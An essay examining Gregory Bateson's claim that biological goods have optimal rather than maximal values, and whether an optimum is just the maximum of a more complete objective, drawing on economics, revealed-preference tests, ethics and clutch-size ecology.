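# Optimal and maximal values: whether Bateson's distinction is real or describes an incomplete objective

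## Bateson's claim that biological goods have a best amount

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who helped bring cybernetics, the study of feedback and self-correction in machines, organisms and societies, into the social sciences. He held that the things living creatures need or enjoy have a best amount, beyond which more does harm. He thought money was an exception, because people treat a larger sum as better than a smaller one no matter how much they already have. This contrast between optimal and maximal values may reflect a real difference in how living things value, or it may come from an incomplete list of what somebody cares about. Bateson made the claim twice, thirty years apart, and the two versions differ.

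### The claim in *Mind and Nature*

Bateson (1979) set out the later version in about a page of *Mind and Nature*, under a heading that denies that biology contains any monotone "values". He defines a monotone value as one that either only increases or only decreases. In his view, the things that are good for an organism are never monotone. His examples include items of diet, temperature, entertainment and sex. Each has a quantity at which its value is highest. Above that quantity it "becomes toxic", and an organism that gets less is deprived.

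Bateson's first example is calcium. An organism needs a certain amount in its diet, and more than that poisons it. He extends the point to oxygen, to foods and to "probably all components of relationship". He says that people can have too much psychotherapy, and that a relationship with no combat is dull while one with too much is toxic, so a desirable relationship has an optimal amount of conflict. A chemist can weigh calcium and a physician can observe the harm, but nobody has a unit for conflict between spouses. Bateson gives no figures for either.

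A simple curve fixes the terms. Let *x* be the amount of calcium in someone's daily diet, in arbitrary units. This amount is a variable, a measurable quantity of something, and it is distinct from how good that quantity is. An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose that for this person the rule is

V(*x*) = 10*x* − *x*²

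With no calcium, V is 0. It rises to 25 at five units and falls back to 0 at ten. Two units and eight units both score 16, so too little and too much can be equally bad. The optimum, in Bateson's sense, is five units of calcium, and the maximum is the level of goodness that amount gives, 25. For money, on the view he attributes to its admirers, the curve would be something like V(*m*) = *m*. This curve is monotone and has no optimum, because a larger sum is always better.

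Bateson's next section, on size, contains a fable that explains why a curve would turn over. A geneticist creates a horse twice as long, high and thick as an ordinary Clydesdale. It weighs eight times as much and cannot stand. It overheats because its skin has only four times the normal area and is twice as thick. Its windpipe and gullet have four times the normal cross section but must supply eight times the body. Surface grows as the square of length and volume as the cube, and problems arise when quantities that grow at different rates depend on each other. The calcium formula has the same structure. Its benefit, 10*x*, grows in proportion to the dose, while its harm, *x*², grows faster and eventually overtakes it. An objective that counted only the benefit would be monotone. Subtracting the harm gives a more complete objective, meaning an objective function that also counts effects a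 simpler one left out.

The fable also shows that an optimum depends on the creature. Bateson remarks that an elephant would be no better off much smaller, nor a shrew much bigger.

Nutrition science supports Bateson on diet, except that the best amount is often a range. *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2021), from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an acceptable range of intake for nutrients, within which only a small share of a population is at risk of deficiency or toxicity. The risk of deficiency rises below that range, and the risk of toxicity rises above it. As intake increases, the body can absorb less of a nutrient or excrete more of it, which keeps the internal level steady up to a point, and people differ in where these mechanisms stop working. A realistic curve for calcium would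 therefore have a broad, fairly flat top instead of the peak at exactly five in the formula above.

The same document contains a case that Bateson's heading leaves out. For food additives and pesticides, More and colleagues explain, regulators assume that zero exposure carries no risk, and they set an upper limit but no lower one. The value of a pesticide residue to the person who eats it presumably never rises with the amount, and by Bateson's definition a value that only decreases is monotone. So biology does have monotone values, if harmful things are counted. This example counts against his heading but not his text, which is limited to what is in some sense good for the organism. Copper is a nutrient that farmers also use as a pesticide, and the European authority's separate assessments of it diverged.

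Bateson contrasts biological goods with money, which he says is "always transitively valued", giving the example that people prefer $1,001 to $1,000. "Transitively" is the wrong word. He is describing a monotone value, where more is always preferred to less. A preference is transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The person with the calcium curve prefers five units to eight, eight to ten, and five to ten. Those preferences are transitive, but the optimum is still five. The slip matters because Bateson's earlier essay raises transitivity as a separate issue.

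Bateson also hedges his claim about money. He says more money is only "supposedly" always better, and allows that money too may become toxic beyond a certain point if one considers it "not by itself, but as acting on human beings who own it". Calcium is also toxic only through its effect on the person who swallows too much of it. If money is judged the same way, the contrast is between valuing a thing by itself and valuing it by what it does to its owner, rather than between money and calcium. Bateson's target seems to be what he calls the philosophy of money, the presupposition that more is better without end. He calls it "totally antibiological", though he observes that living things can apparently learn it. He offered no evidence on whether extra money does in fact stop helping people, which is an empirical question.

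### The earlier version, from Bali

Bateson published "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" in 1949 and reprinted it in his collected papers, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). The essay grew out of his fieldwork. Among the Iatmul of New Guinea, he had found rivalries that escalated, as when one man's boasting provoked another's, which provoked more from the first. He called this process schismogenesis. In Bali, where he worked with the anthropologist Margaret Mead in the 1930s, he found almost none of it, and he wanted to know what motivated people who were not trying to outdo each other.

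Bateson's point of comparison was the theory of games, the mathematics of strategic choice developed by John von Neumann, whom he knew personally. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, both men belonged to the core group of an interdisciplinary series of meetings that opened in New York in March 1946. That September, Bateson organized a side meeting where social scientists could hear von Neumann and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The players in von Neumann's games care about a single scale of value, in effect money, and can keep losing forever without being ruined. Bateson objected that mammals, including people, can die, economically or otherwise, and that their value scale "is not simple and monotone".

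Bateson supports his point about value scales with several claims, each of which could be true without the others. One is that goods cannot replace each other. Calcium cannot replace vitamins, for example, and an amino acid cannot replace oxygen. That is true, but it does not imply that any good has a best amount. Suppose a creature's welfare equals the smaller of its calcium supply and its vitamin supply. Extra calcium cannot make up for missing vitamins, yet more of either never harms the creature.

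The claim about limits comes closest to the later book. Bateson says that an animal must keep its supply of each good "within tolerable limits" and does not strive to maximize it, since too much may be as harmful as too little. A system's tolerance range is the interval between the lowest and highest values of a variable that it can survive. Here Bateson describes a range, as nutritionists do, rather than a single best quantity. He also describes what the animal must do to survive, which leaves open whether one point in the range is better than another.

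He then remarks, without giving evidence, that it is doubtful "whether mammalian preference is always transitive". If it is not, an animal could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of numbers can rank options preferred in this way, which would be a more basic problem for maximization than the existence of best amounts.

Bateson's last claim is about society. He thinks the human value system is at bottom "multidimensional and nonmaximizing", but that circumstances can make people strive to maximize one or a few simple variables, such as money, prestige or power. When people recognize that they are competing, competition reduces their many values to "very simple and even linear and monotone terms". This offers an explanation of how living creatures come to learn the philosophy of money, which he mentions in the 1979 passage but does not explain. Bateson says that the reduction happens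 "inevitably", which is far more than a comparison of a few societies could establish.

Bali was Bateson's example of a society that had escaped it. He reports that the Balinese were careful with pennies but saved only until they had enough to spend lavishly on a ceremony. Other Balinese somewhat disliked the few who tried to increase their wealth steadily, and thought them odd. Bateson compares the pattern to a relaxation oscillation, an engineering term for a slow build-up followed by a sudden discharge. Village finances followed the rule that "the village does not lose", so when the village sold an animal from its herd, it could not accept less than it had paid. He stresses that this rule sets a minimum and does not require the village to make its treasury as large as possible.

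Bateson admits one exception, the fine for an offense against the village, which he counts as a simple variable that the village did appear to maximize. It started small, rose steeply if the offender delayed, and became enormous if he refused to pay, at which point he also lost his membership in the community. But the village could excuse part of it once he gave way, so the fine looks more like a correction than a quantity anyone wanted as large as possible. All of this is based on an ethnographer's general impressions, without counts, and Bateson himself thought the hypotheses of social science were still too vague for a decisive test.

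In Bateson's account, the Balinese sought balance, but the way he describes this causes trouble for his own thesis. He says that neither the individual nor the village tries to maximize any simple variable, then writes that they seem to "maximize something which we may call stability". He warns that he may be using "stability" in a highly metaphorical way, but he gives no such warning about "maximize".

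Bateson offers a small model in which several identical players compete in a game where they can go bankrupt, and an umpire who can change the rules or the odds tries to prevent any bankruptcies. The umpire is in more or less continual conflict with the players, because each of them is trying to increase some simple variable while he wants a steady state. Bateson says we may rephrase the umpire's aim as an attempt to "maximize the chances" against the maximization of any single simple variable. This could mean maximizing the chance that no variable grows unchecked, or maximizing the chance of survival rather than the size of any one variable. On either interpretation, the umpire wants a probability to be as high as possible, so he has an objective function. Bateson then replaces the umpire with a village council of the players themselves, who protect the steady state in council and compete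 outside it. Finally, to bring the model closer to Bali, he gives the players motives for maintaining the steady state in daily life as well.

Bateson's 1949 claim therefore depends largely on the word "simple". He denied that the Balinese maximize money or prestige, but he did not rule out that they maximize something else. He drew on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby for the point that complex systems last only if no variable goes on increasing.

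### The objection and three readings

The standard objection to Bateson is that the best amount of calcium is just the amount that maximizes a more complete objective function, such as one for health. On this view, anyone who aims at the optimum is also maximizing, and money looks different only because people who always want more of it ignore its other effects.

Whether the objection defeats the distinction depends on what Bateson meant, and his texts allow three readings. He may have been warning that people and institutions keep pursuing more of one thing because their objectives omit the effects that would give them reason to stop. His later criticism of conscious purpose fits this reading, as does a remark by his student Mark Engel. In the 1971 preface to the collected essays, Engel wrote that a man who believes more of a good thing is always better will not see his errors, because he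 will not look for evidence of them.

Bateson may instead have been describing satiation, the point at which more of a good stops benefiting the person who has it. On this reading, calcium and money differ in whether, and how soon, a person reaches that point.

The third possibility is that he meant regulation, which is keeping a variable near a target or within limits by correcting departures. An organism can regulate its calcium without maximizing anything. The 1949 wording, in which an animal has to keep each supply within tolerable limits, fits this reading best. The 1979 wording instead refers to a quantity that has the highest value, which implies a curve with a maximum.

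## Rewriting an optimum as a maximum, and when the rewriting says anything

The objection that a best amount is only the maximum of a more complete objective rests on a valid argument, but that argument proves less than it seems to. In its loosest form, the objection would be true of any behavior.

### The objection in steps

Suppose Bateson is right that one daily amount of calcium is best for a particular person, and call that amount *b*.

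1. The amount *b* is better for this person than any other amount.
2. Some function V gives *b* a higher number than it gives any other amount.
3. Therefore V has its peak at *b*.
4. Therefore anyone who chooses *b* maximizes V.

The first premise is Bateson's own claim. If the best amount is a range, as nutritionists find, then every amount within the range maximizes V.

The second premise needs only a function that peaks at *b*. It does not need one that ranks every amount against every other, which does not exist for some orderings. Let V be 1 at *b* and 0 everywhere else. This function exists whenever the first premise is true, even if nobody knows how the inferior amounts compare. The remaining steps follow from the meanings of "peak" and "maximize", so anyone who thinks calcium has a best amount has to accept the conclusion.

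Bateson can accept this rewriting without giving up much. "Calcium has an optimum" describes a variable, while "V is at its maximum" describes how good the outcome is, so both can be true of the same meal. A person can have too much calcium but not too much V, because a higher V means a better outcome by definition. The two sides conflict only where Bateson goes further, as he did in 1949 when he called the human value system "nonmaximizing".

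The argument does show that whether a value is monotone depends on the quantity it is measured against. The calcium curve 10*x* − *x*² can also be written as 25 − *d*², where *d* is the distance from the optimum of five units. The value always falls as *d* increases, so it is monotone in the size of the error but not in the amount of calcium. Bateson's claim about calcium still holds, because the amount is what dieters consume. But anyone who claims that biology contains no monotone values has to specify which quantities the claim covers.

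Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the fourth century BC. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that moral virtue lies between excess and deficiency. People can feel fear, confidence, anger or pity too much or too little, and virtue involves feeling them at the right times, toward the right people and with the right motive. He says virtue is a mean in its essence but an extreme "in respect of what is best and right". He concludes that there can be no excess of courage, because "what is intermediate is in a sense an extreme". Confidence is a variable with an optimum, and courage is Aristotle's name for getting it right.

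He also saw that the best amount depends on the person. If ten pounds of food a day is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six, the midpoint, because six might be too little for Milo, a famous athlete, and too much for a beginner. Aristotle also allowed for things with no good amount, as regulators do with pesticide residues. Theft and murder are wrong however a person commits them, so they have no mean. He did not propose a scale of goodness, and he left a prudent person to find the mean in each case by reasoning. His text is a precedent for the view that an optimum and an extreme are compatible, but it does not support the further idea that a single function measures how far people fall short.

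### Why the peak does not fix the function

We can know where a curve peaks and still know very little about the rest of it. Suppose the best amount of something is 10. Three different functions could all peak there. Under −(*x* − 10)², doubling an error makes it four times as bad. Under −|*x* − 10|, each extra unit of error does the same harm. Under a function that is 1 at exactly 10 and 0 elsewhere, all errors are equally bad.

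Now suppose the choice is between 13 units for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 10 or 16. The usual way to evaluate a gamble is by its expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. On the first function, 13 units score −9. The gamble gives an even chance of 0 or −36, so its expected value is −18.

| Objective function | 13 for certain | Even gamble on 10 or 16 | Choice |
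|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance from 10 | −9 | −18 | The certain 13 |
| Minus the distance from 10 | −3 | −3 | Indifferent |
| 1 at exactly 10, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.5 | The gamble |

Someone with the third function gambles because 13 is sure to miss the target, while the gamble hits it half the time. All three people think 10 is best and are maximizing, yet they act differently. If nothing else were at stake, the first two would agree on every choice between guaranteed amounts, so an observer who offered only such choices could not tell them apart.

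The three also differ in how much they would give up to reach the optimum. Suppose each has 16 units and can get rid of any quantity by giving up something worth 4 per unit on the same scale as V. The person with the first function goes down to 12 and stops, because below that point they would gain less than 4 per unit removed. The person with the second function gains only 1 for each unit removed and stays at 16. The person with the third also stays at 16, because they would have to give up 24 for an improvement of 1. This matters for Bateson's animals, which need many goods at once and may have to sacrifice some of one to get another. Even a complete list of their best amounts would not predict what they do when they cannot have them all.

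A function whose maximum matches what a system does is an as-if representation of that system, whether or not anything in the system computes it. A marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl behaves as if it were maximizing its depth, though it compares no positions. Economists commonly understand maximization the same way. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) describes the usual view that people choose as if they were picking the best available option according to a complete ranking.

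Such a representation can be useful, since anyone who knows the shape of the bowl can predict where the marble will stop. But it can also be worthless. If a man eats seven plums, an observer can define a function that is 1 for eating seven plums and 0 for anything else, and the man will have maximized it. The observer could have defined a similar function if the man had eaten six plums or none, so the function adds nothing to what the observer already saw.

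### Whether everyone maximizes something

Economists have argued over whether their own general version of the objection, that everyone maximizes something, is empty in this way. Herbert Simon and Harvey Leibenstein denied that people always maximize, and Simon proposed that they often settle for an option that is good enough. Lawrence Boland answered them in a 1981 article, "On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis", and repeated the argument in *The neoclassical maximization hypothesis*, a chapter of his 1992 book.

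Boland's argument is about logical form. One black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can verify it. One example verifies the statement that a black swan exists, but no search, however long, can refute it. Boland thinks the economists' premise, "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize," combines the two forms. Nobody can verify it, because nobody can examine every decision-maker. Nobody can refute it either, because if a critic produces a consumer who seems to maximize nothing, a defender can always ask how the critic knows the consumer isn't maximizing something.

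Boland thinks the premise could be false, although nobody could ever show it, so he does not consider it a tautology, a statement true by its form alone, such as "I am here or I am not here". He places it in the metaphysics of economics, the assumptions that researchers choose not to question to see how much they can explain with them. Anyone who dislikes the premise can build a rival model and see which fits the data better.

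If Boland is right, Bateson's critics can answer every example he gives. If Bateson described a Balinese villager who saves only until he can pay for a ceremony, they could reply that the villager must be maximizing something. Since they could reply this way equally well whatever Bateson observed, the reply is no evidence that he misdescribed the villager.

Bruce Caldwell, another economist who writes on method, accepted Boland's conclusion in 1983 but for a different reason. As Dasgupta and colleagues summarize his reply, the premise does not specify what people maximize. The claim that they maximize "glitch", when nobody knows what glitch is, would be no less testable. Caldwell also argued that apparently inconsistent choices prove nothing, since the person's preferences or information may have changed between them.

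The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin disagreed with Boland about the logic. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, interprets the "something" as an objective function that represents all of a consumer's preferences. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers *A* to *B*, considers *B* at least as good as *C*, and considers *C* at least as good as *A*. Any function that represented those preferences would have to satisfy

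V(*A*) > V(*B*) ≥ V(*C*) ≥ V(*A*)

which would make V(*A*) greater than itself. No function can do this, whatever it measures, so one such cycle refutes the claim that this consumer has one. The critic does not have to search through all possible functions and reject them in turn. Bateson's passing doubt about transitivity in mammals was a doubt of this kind.

An example that Mongin takes from Simon shows where the emptiness comes from. Suppose someone proposes that, for two measured quantities *x* and *y*, there is a constant *k* such that *y* = *kx* in every observation. Two observations can refute this. If *y* is 2 when *x* is 1, and 6 when *x* is 2, no single *k* fits both. If the order of the words is reversed, so that for every observation there is some *k* with *y* = *kx*, the proposal becomes absurdly weak, because *k* can be 2 for the first observation and 3 for the second.

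The claim that everyone maximizes something has the same two versions. It has content if one function must account for all of a person's choices, but not if each choice may have its own function, as with the man and his plums. Boland's imagined defender, who can always suggest that the consumer is maximizing something else, relies on the second version.

Dasgupta and colleagues also reject Boland's logic, using a deliberately silly hypothesis as a counterexample. It states that for every person brought up outside a clinic, there is an air pollutant that the person breathed in infancy and that makes everyone so exposed completely bald by twenty-five. Boland thought hypotheses of this form were irrefutable, but anyone brought up outside a clinic who still has hair after twenty-five refutes this one. They reply to Caldwell that the test does not depend on what a person maximizes, because even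 someone who maximizes glitch has to choose consistently.

Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, rejected both Boland's analysis and Mongin's conclusion that the hypothesis is falsifiable. Still, Mongin's cycle establishes, by simple arithmetic, the narrow point that a fixed function excludes some patterns of preference. It remains doubtful whether an observer can ever be sure of having found one.

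### A test that uses purchases

Economists infer shoppers' preferences from prices and purchases. The method goes back to a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 and Hal Varian developed in 1982. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she considers the first at least as good. If the other bundle was cheaper and she always prefers more to less, she reveals that she strictly prefers the one she bought.

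Suppose that on Monday an apple costs 1 coin and a pear costs 2. She buys one apple and two pears, the bundle (1, 2), and spends 5 coins. The bundle (2, 1) would have cost only 4, leaving a coin for a third apple, so she could also have afforded (3, 1). She regards (1, 2) as at least as good as (3, 1), because she chose it, and (3, 1) as better than (2, 1), because it has one more apple. She therefore prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1).

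On Tuesday the prices are reversed, so an apple costs 2 coins and a pear costs 1. She buys (2, 1), again for 5 coins, although (1, 2) would have cost 4. By the same reasoning, she prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2). No function that rises with the amount of fruit can rank each bundle above the other, so she is not maximizing any such function.

She has broken the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also forbids longer cycles of the same kind. Afriat showed that any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP is consistent with maximizing a continuous function that increases with the amount of every good (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

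Afriat's proof also supplies a way to check. Give each purchase *t* a number *u* for how good it was, and a positive number λ for how much a coin was worth on that occasion. The purchases satisfy GARP if, and only if, some choice of these numbers satisfies the following inequality for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*:

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of bundle *t* at those prices)

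For the shopper above, the difference in cost is −1 on both days, so the inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive.

The choices of a shopper who buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper don't have this problem. She buys 2 apples and 1 pear on Monday, and 1 apple and 2 pears on Tuesday. She spends 4 coins each day, and the other bundle would have cost 5. The inequalities hold with both *u*s equal to 0 and both λs equal to 1. Afriat's construction then gives an objective function for her, which for *a* apples and *p* pears is the smaller of *a* + 2*p* − 4 and 2*a* + *p* − 4.

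But the product *a* × *p* fits her purchases equally well, even though it ranks some bundles differently. Afriat's function ranks five apples and no pears above two apples and one pear, with scores of 1 and 0, while the product ranks them the other way, with scores of 0 and 2. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many functions may be consistent with the same finite set of purchases. A record that passes the test shows that she behaves as if she had some objective, but it doesn't show which one, just as the peak at 10 didn't single out one of the three functions that shared it.

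Economists still use the test, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) applies it to both experiments and scanner data on purchases. But the test has content only because of the assumption that more is better. Without some such restriction, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, maximization has no testable implications. A constant function gives every bundle the same number, so whatever the shopper buys is tied for best, and the function fits every possible record of purchases.

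Afriat's theorem excludes the constant function by requiring local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has a strictly better one arbitrarily close to it. A creature with a best amount of every good violates this condition at its optimum, where no nearby bundle is better. The standard test for maximization therefore gets its content from an assumption that rules out the kind of creature Bateson describes.

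The inconsistent shopper may want exactly three pieces of fruit a day and not care which, so that her objective function is −(*a* + *p* − 3)². Both of her purchases come to three pieces, and both score 0, the highest possible value. She would then fail the test even though she maximized the same function on both days. This explanation works only if the coin she could have saved each day was of no use to her. Most economists would doubt that, and it depends on whether people ever have all the money they want.

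The assumption that she wants exactly three pieces of fruit makes maximization testable, just as "more is better" does. It implies that she will take three tomorrow even if the fruit is free, so she would refute it by taking five.

A defender can also redescribe the options. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a man who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and salad over stew on hot ones. His choices look inconsistent until the options are described as "stew in cold weather", "salad in hot weather" and so on. In another of their examples, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes an apple when the tray holds several but an orange when only one apple is left, because taking the last one would be rude.

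Dasgupta and colleagues infer that observing choices in uncontrolled conditions cannot refute maximization, because there are infinitely many ways to describe the options and some description will remove any inconsistency. They add that players in a game may reverse their choices between actions while still pursuing the best outcome. In their example, a player chooses *a* over *b* when the third option is *c*, but *b* over *a* when *d* replaces *c*, because the replacement changes what the opponent will do.

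They go too far in treating this as a special difficulty for maximization, since they concede that a similar problem affects the testing of every hypothesis. Some redescriptions are also better than others. "Stew in cold weather" predicts what the man will eat on the next hot day, and a host could test that by turning up the heating. "Stew on the ninth of March" would also remove the inconsistency, but it would predict nothing about his later choices.

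### The same dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Critics point to cases where the best outcome seems to require a wrong act, such as a judge convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot. A consequentialist can reply that the injustice is itself part of the outcome and makes it worse. Dreier (1993) generalized this reply in *Structures of normative theories*, proposing that we take whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory and "build them into the consequences". If breaking promises is wrong under the theory, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

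The recipe appears to work on almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies it to the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The rewritten theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which he does, and requires him to bring about the best outcome. Dreier later defended the claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. S. A. Schroeder (2017) discusses this claim as the Extensional Equivalence Thesis in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*.

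Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, considers the worry that consequentialism becomes trivial if every moral theory can be rewritten as a form of it. "An action is right if and only if it maximizes the good" would then amount to "an action is right if and only if it is right". He also gives an example of a useless maximand, the number of integers. Every act, right or wrong, maximizes it, because no act can change how many integers there are.

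Brown argues that some theories cannot be rewritten this way. He sets three conditions for consequentialism, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and finds moral theories that violate each of them. For example, some philosophers believe in moral dilemmas, situations where everything a person could do is wrong. But if her possible outcomes are finite in number and can be ranked, at least one is best, and consequentialism makes the act that leads to it right, so no ranking of those outcomes can make all her possible acts wrong.

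Agent neutrality means using one ranking for everybody. On the common-sense view, Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, but on a single ranking two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal. The usual remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to give each person a separate ranking, so that the outcome in which Abe keeps his own promise comes first in his. Brown's conditions rule out separate rankings, but other consequentialists allow them. Part of the disagreement about whether every theory can be rewritten is therefore about how many rankings the rewriter may use, the same issue that Simon's constant raised.

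A rewritten theory can match the original's verdicts perfectly and still explain them differently. One theory holds that lying is wrong because God forbids it. The rewritten theory holds that lying is wrong because outcomes containing the agent's lies rank lower. According to the encyclopedia, one of the standard complaints about such counterpart theories is that they are gimmicky and explain badly. The complaint also applies to functions that describe animal behavior. One animal might compare possible meals and pick the best, while another eats until some internal signal stops it. If both end up with the same amount of calcium, a single function describes both, but it misrepresents how at least one of them reached that amount.

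### When a more complete objective adds information

A more complete objective adds information about a case if someone can specify it without first looking at the amounts or choices it is meant to explain, and if it then predicts cases that weren't used to construct it. Suppose, for example, that physiologists measure the benefit of *x* units of calcium to a man's bones as 10*x*, and separately measure the harm elsewhere in his body as *x*². They can then calculate the optimum, five units, from those measurements without assuming it.

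The physiologists can now make a prediction about a woman who is like him except that she absorbs only half the calcium she swallows. Her benefit is 10 × (*x*/2) and her harm is (*x*/2)², so her objective function is 5*x* − *x*²/4, which peaks at ten units. If she does best on five, something in their account is wrong. A function that is 1 at five units and 0 elsewhere also peaks at five units for the man, but it implies nothing about the woman.

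Bateson's oversized horse passes the test easily, because anyone who knows how weight and skin area grow with length can predict the overheating before the geneticist begins. Optimality models in biology attempt the same kind of reasoning about real animals. Bateson also said the Balinese seem to maximize "stability", but this example does worse because he offered no way to measure stability apart from the customs it was supposed to explain. His umpire is a better example, since an observer could count the players who go bankrupt and see whether a change in the rules makes bankruptcy less common.

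## Objectives that leave things out

If Bateson was warning about incomplete objectives, a variable has a best amount because pushing it too far harms something that a simpler objective does not count. Suppose a farmer spreads fertilizer on a field beside a lake. Each unit adds 12 to the value of his crop, and *x* units wash enough nitrogen into the lake to do *x*² worth of damage to the fishing. The total value is

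V(*x*) = 12*x* − *x*²

The best amount is six units, for a total value of 36. A farmer who counts only his crop has the objective 12*x*, which is monotone, so he keeps spreading until he runs out of fertilizer. For the first six units, he improves the total just as someone who counted everything would. At 12 units the damage cancels the whole benefit, and at 20 the total is −160.

Suppose a bed of reeds grows along the shore and halves the damage. The total becomes 12*x* − *x*²/2, and the best amount doubles to 12 units. If the water drains somewhere harmless instead, the total is just 12*x*, and there is no best amount.

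We can therefore test whether an optimum exists because of an omitted effect by changing that effect while keeping the benefit the same. If it does, the optimum should move. (If both double, the best amount is still six.) A farmer who spread six units out of habit would still spread six after the reeds grew. The reeds also wouldn't change the amount if the limit came from fertilizer burning the crop, where the good itself becomes toxic.

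### What purpose overlooks

Bateson's August 1968 London lecture "Conscious Purpose versus Nature" and a paper he wrote for a conference the month before both support this reading. In both, he argues that people notice mainly what bears on their purposes. Someone who wants D learns that B leads to C and that C leads to D, so he brings about B. But living systems consist largely of loops, and Bateson writes that conscious attention reveals only "arcs of circuits". D may affect B through routes the person never traced.

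Bateson illustrates the point with a version of the Garden of Eden. Two apes named Adam and Eve want a fruit that hangs out of reach, so Adam stacks one box on another and gets it. Thrilled, they start to plan everything. Soon the topsoil disappears, some plants become weeds and some animals become pests, and Adam blames a vengeful God. Bateson makes a similar complaint about medicine. Doctors pick a disease, look for a way to prevent or cure it, and move on to the next, so they learn little about how the parts of the body depend on each other. He admits that some of the resulting tricks, such as the polio vaccine, are very valuable.

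These examples involve two kinds of omission. The farmer may ignore the lake because he doesn't know that nitrogen reaches it, or because the fishing is not his concern. In the first case his objective may be complete, and the mistake is in his beliefs. Adam, for example, presumably wanted to keep his topsoil. Most of what Bateson wrote about consciousness concerns this kind of ignorance, which better information could correct.

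Bateson's remarks about organizations concern the objective itself. He lists companies, unions, political parties and nations among "self-maximizing entities", and imagines a Mr. Smith whose colleagues expect him to think only of the company's purposes in the boardroom. Smith may know all about the lake, but more information would not help, because his role requires him to disregard it. Bateson adds that people in Smith's position fortunately never manage this completely.

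The loops also make the fertilizer formula too simple. It assigns a fixed harm to each amount of nitrogen, but in a real lake or wood the harm depends on how everything else responds, and it may arrive late. If someone kills the thrushes in a wood, Bateson says, other parts of the system will change exponentially until something stops them, and whatever stops them may also do harm. If only hunger limits a population, for example, the survivors will be half starved and the pasture overgrazed. An objective function that ranked whole histories of the wood could account for all this, so the loops do not refute the standard objection to Bateson, but they make the more complete objective much harder to write down.

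### Why great tits do not lay more eggs

If a bird's reproductive success depended only on how many eggs she laid, more would always be better. But parents with a large brood have less food for each chick, so the ornithologist David Lack argued in 1947 that natural selection favors the clutch that yields the most surviving young. As an invented example, suppose each of *n* chicks has a chance of 1 − *n*/20 of surviving to breed. The expected number of survivors is then *n* − *n*²/20, which peaks at five when *n* is ten. This formula has the same shape as the farmer's, except that the loss comes from underfeeding the chicks instead of damaging the lake.

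The great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford, helped inspire Lack's idea. Researchers have ringed these birds and followed them through their lives since 1947. On average, the birds lay fewer eggs than the number that would produce the most surviving young from one nest. So either selection has not produced the best clutch size, or Lack's objective leaves something out.

George Williams suggested in 1966 that counting only the young from one brood leaves out the parents' survival. A McGraw Hill textbook explains that a bird who exhausts herself on one brood may not live to raise another, so the best clutch for her lifetime is smaller than the most productive one. This would explain why birds lay fewer eggs than the most productive number. But Boyce and Perrins concluded in *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment* (1987) that the effect of breeding on adult survival was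 neither necessary nor sufficient to explain clutch size in great tits.

They proposed that Lack had left out the variation between years. In years when few young survive, birds with large clutches suffer much more than birds with small ones. Large clutches therefore do worse on average than one would expect from a good year, and their results vary more.

Variation between years matters because each year's growth multiplies the last. Suppose a cautious bird leaves four breeding offspring in a good year and four in a bad one, while a bold bird leaves eight in a good year and one in a bad one. The bold bird has the higher ordinary average, 4.5 against 4. But if their offspring inherit their habits, after one year of each kind the cautious line has 4 × 4 = 16 members and the bold line has 8 × 1 = 8, whichever year comes first. The geometric mean is the constant yearly number that would give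 the same final product, here 4 for the cautious line and √8, or about 2.8, for the bold one. Boyce and Perrins found that a geometric-mean estimate of fitness best predicted the average clutch laid by the birds they studied.

The calculation so far assumes that parents die after breeding. According to *Post fledging survival of Great Tits Parus major in relation to sex*, only about half of adult great tits die each year, and the survivors reduce the effect of a bad season. Suppose a cautious parent adds 0.4 new breeders every year, while a bold one adds 0.8 in a good year and 0.1 in a bad year. If all parents die, the cautious line changes by a factor of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over one good year and one bad year, and the bold line by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If half the parents survive, each yearly figure rises by 0.5, and the products become 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. If nine in ten survive,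 the bold line does slightly better, with 1.70 against 1.69. As the test requires, the better strategy changes with a factor, adult survival, that a count of one nest's young leaves out.

Field evidence for such shifts is mixed. *Ecological harshness has a weak influence on reproductive trade-offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1980 study of magpies in which Göran Högstedt found that the best clutch size depended mainly on territory quality. The average clutch size was best only for birds with average territories. The side-cost reading predicts this if an extra chick takes less effort to feed where food is plentiful.

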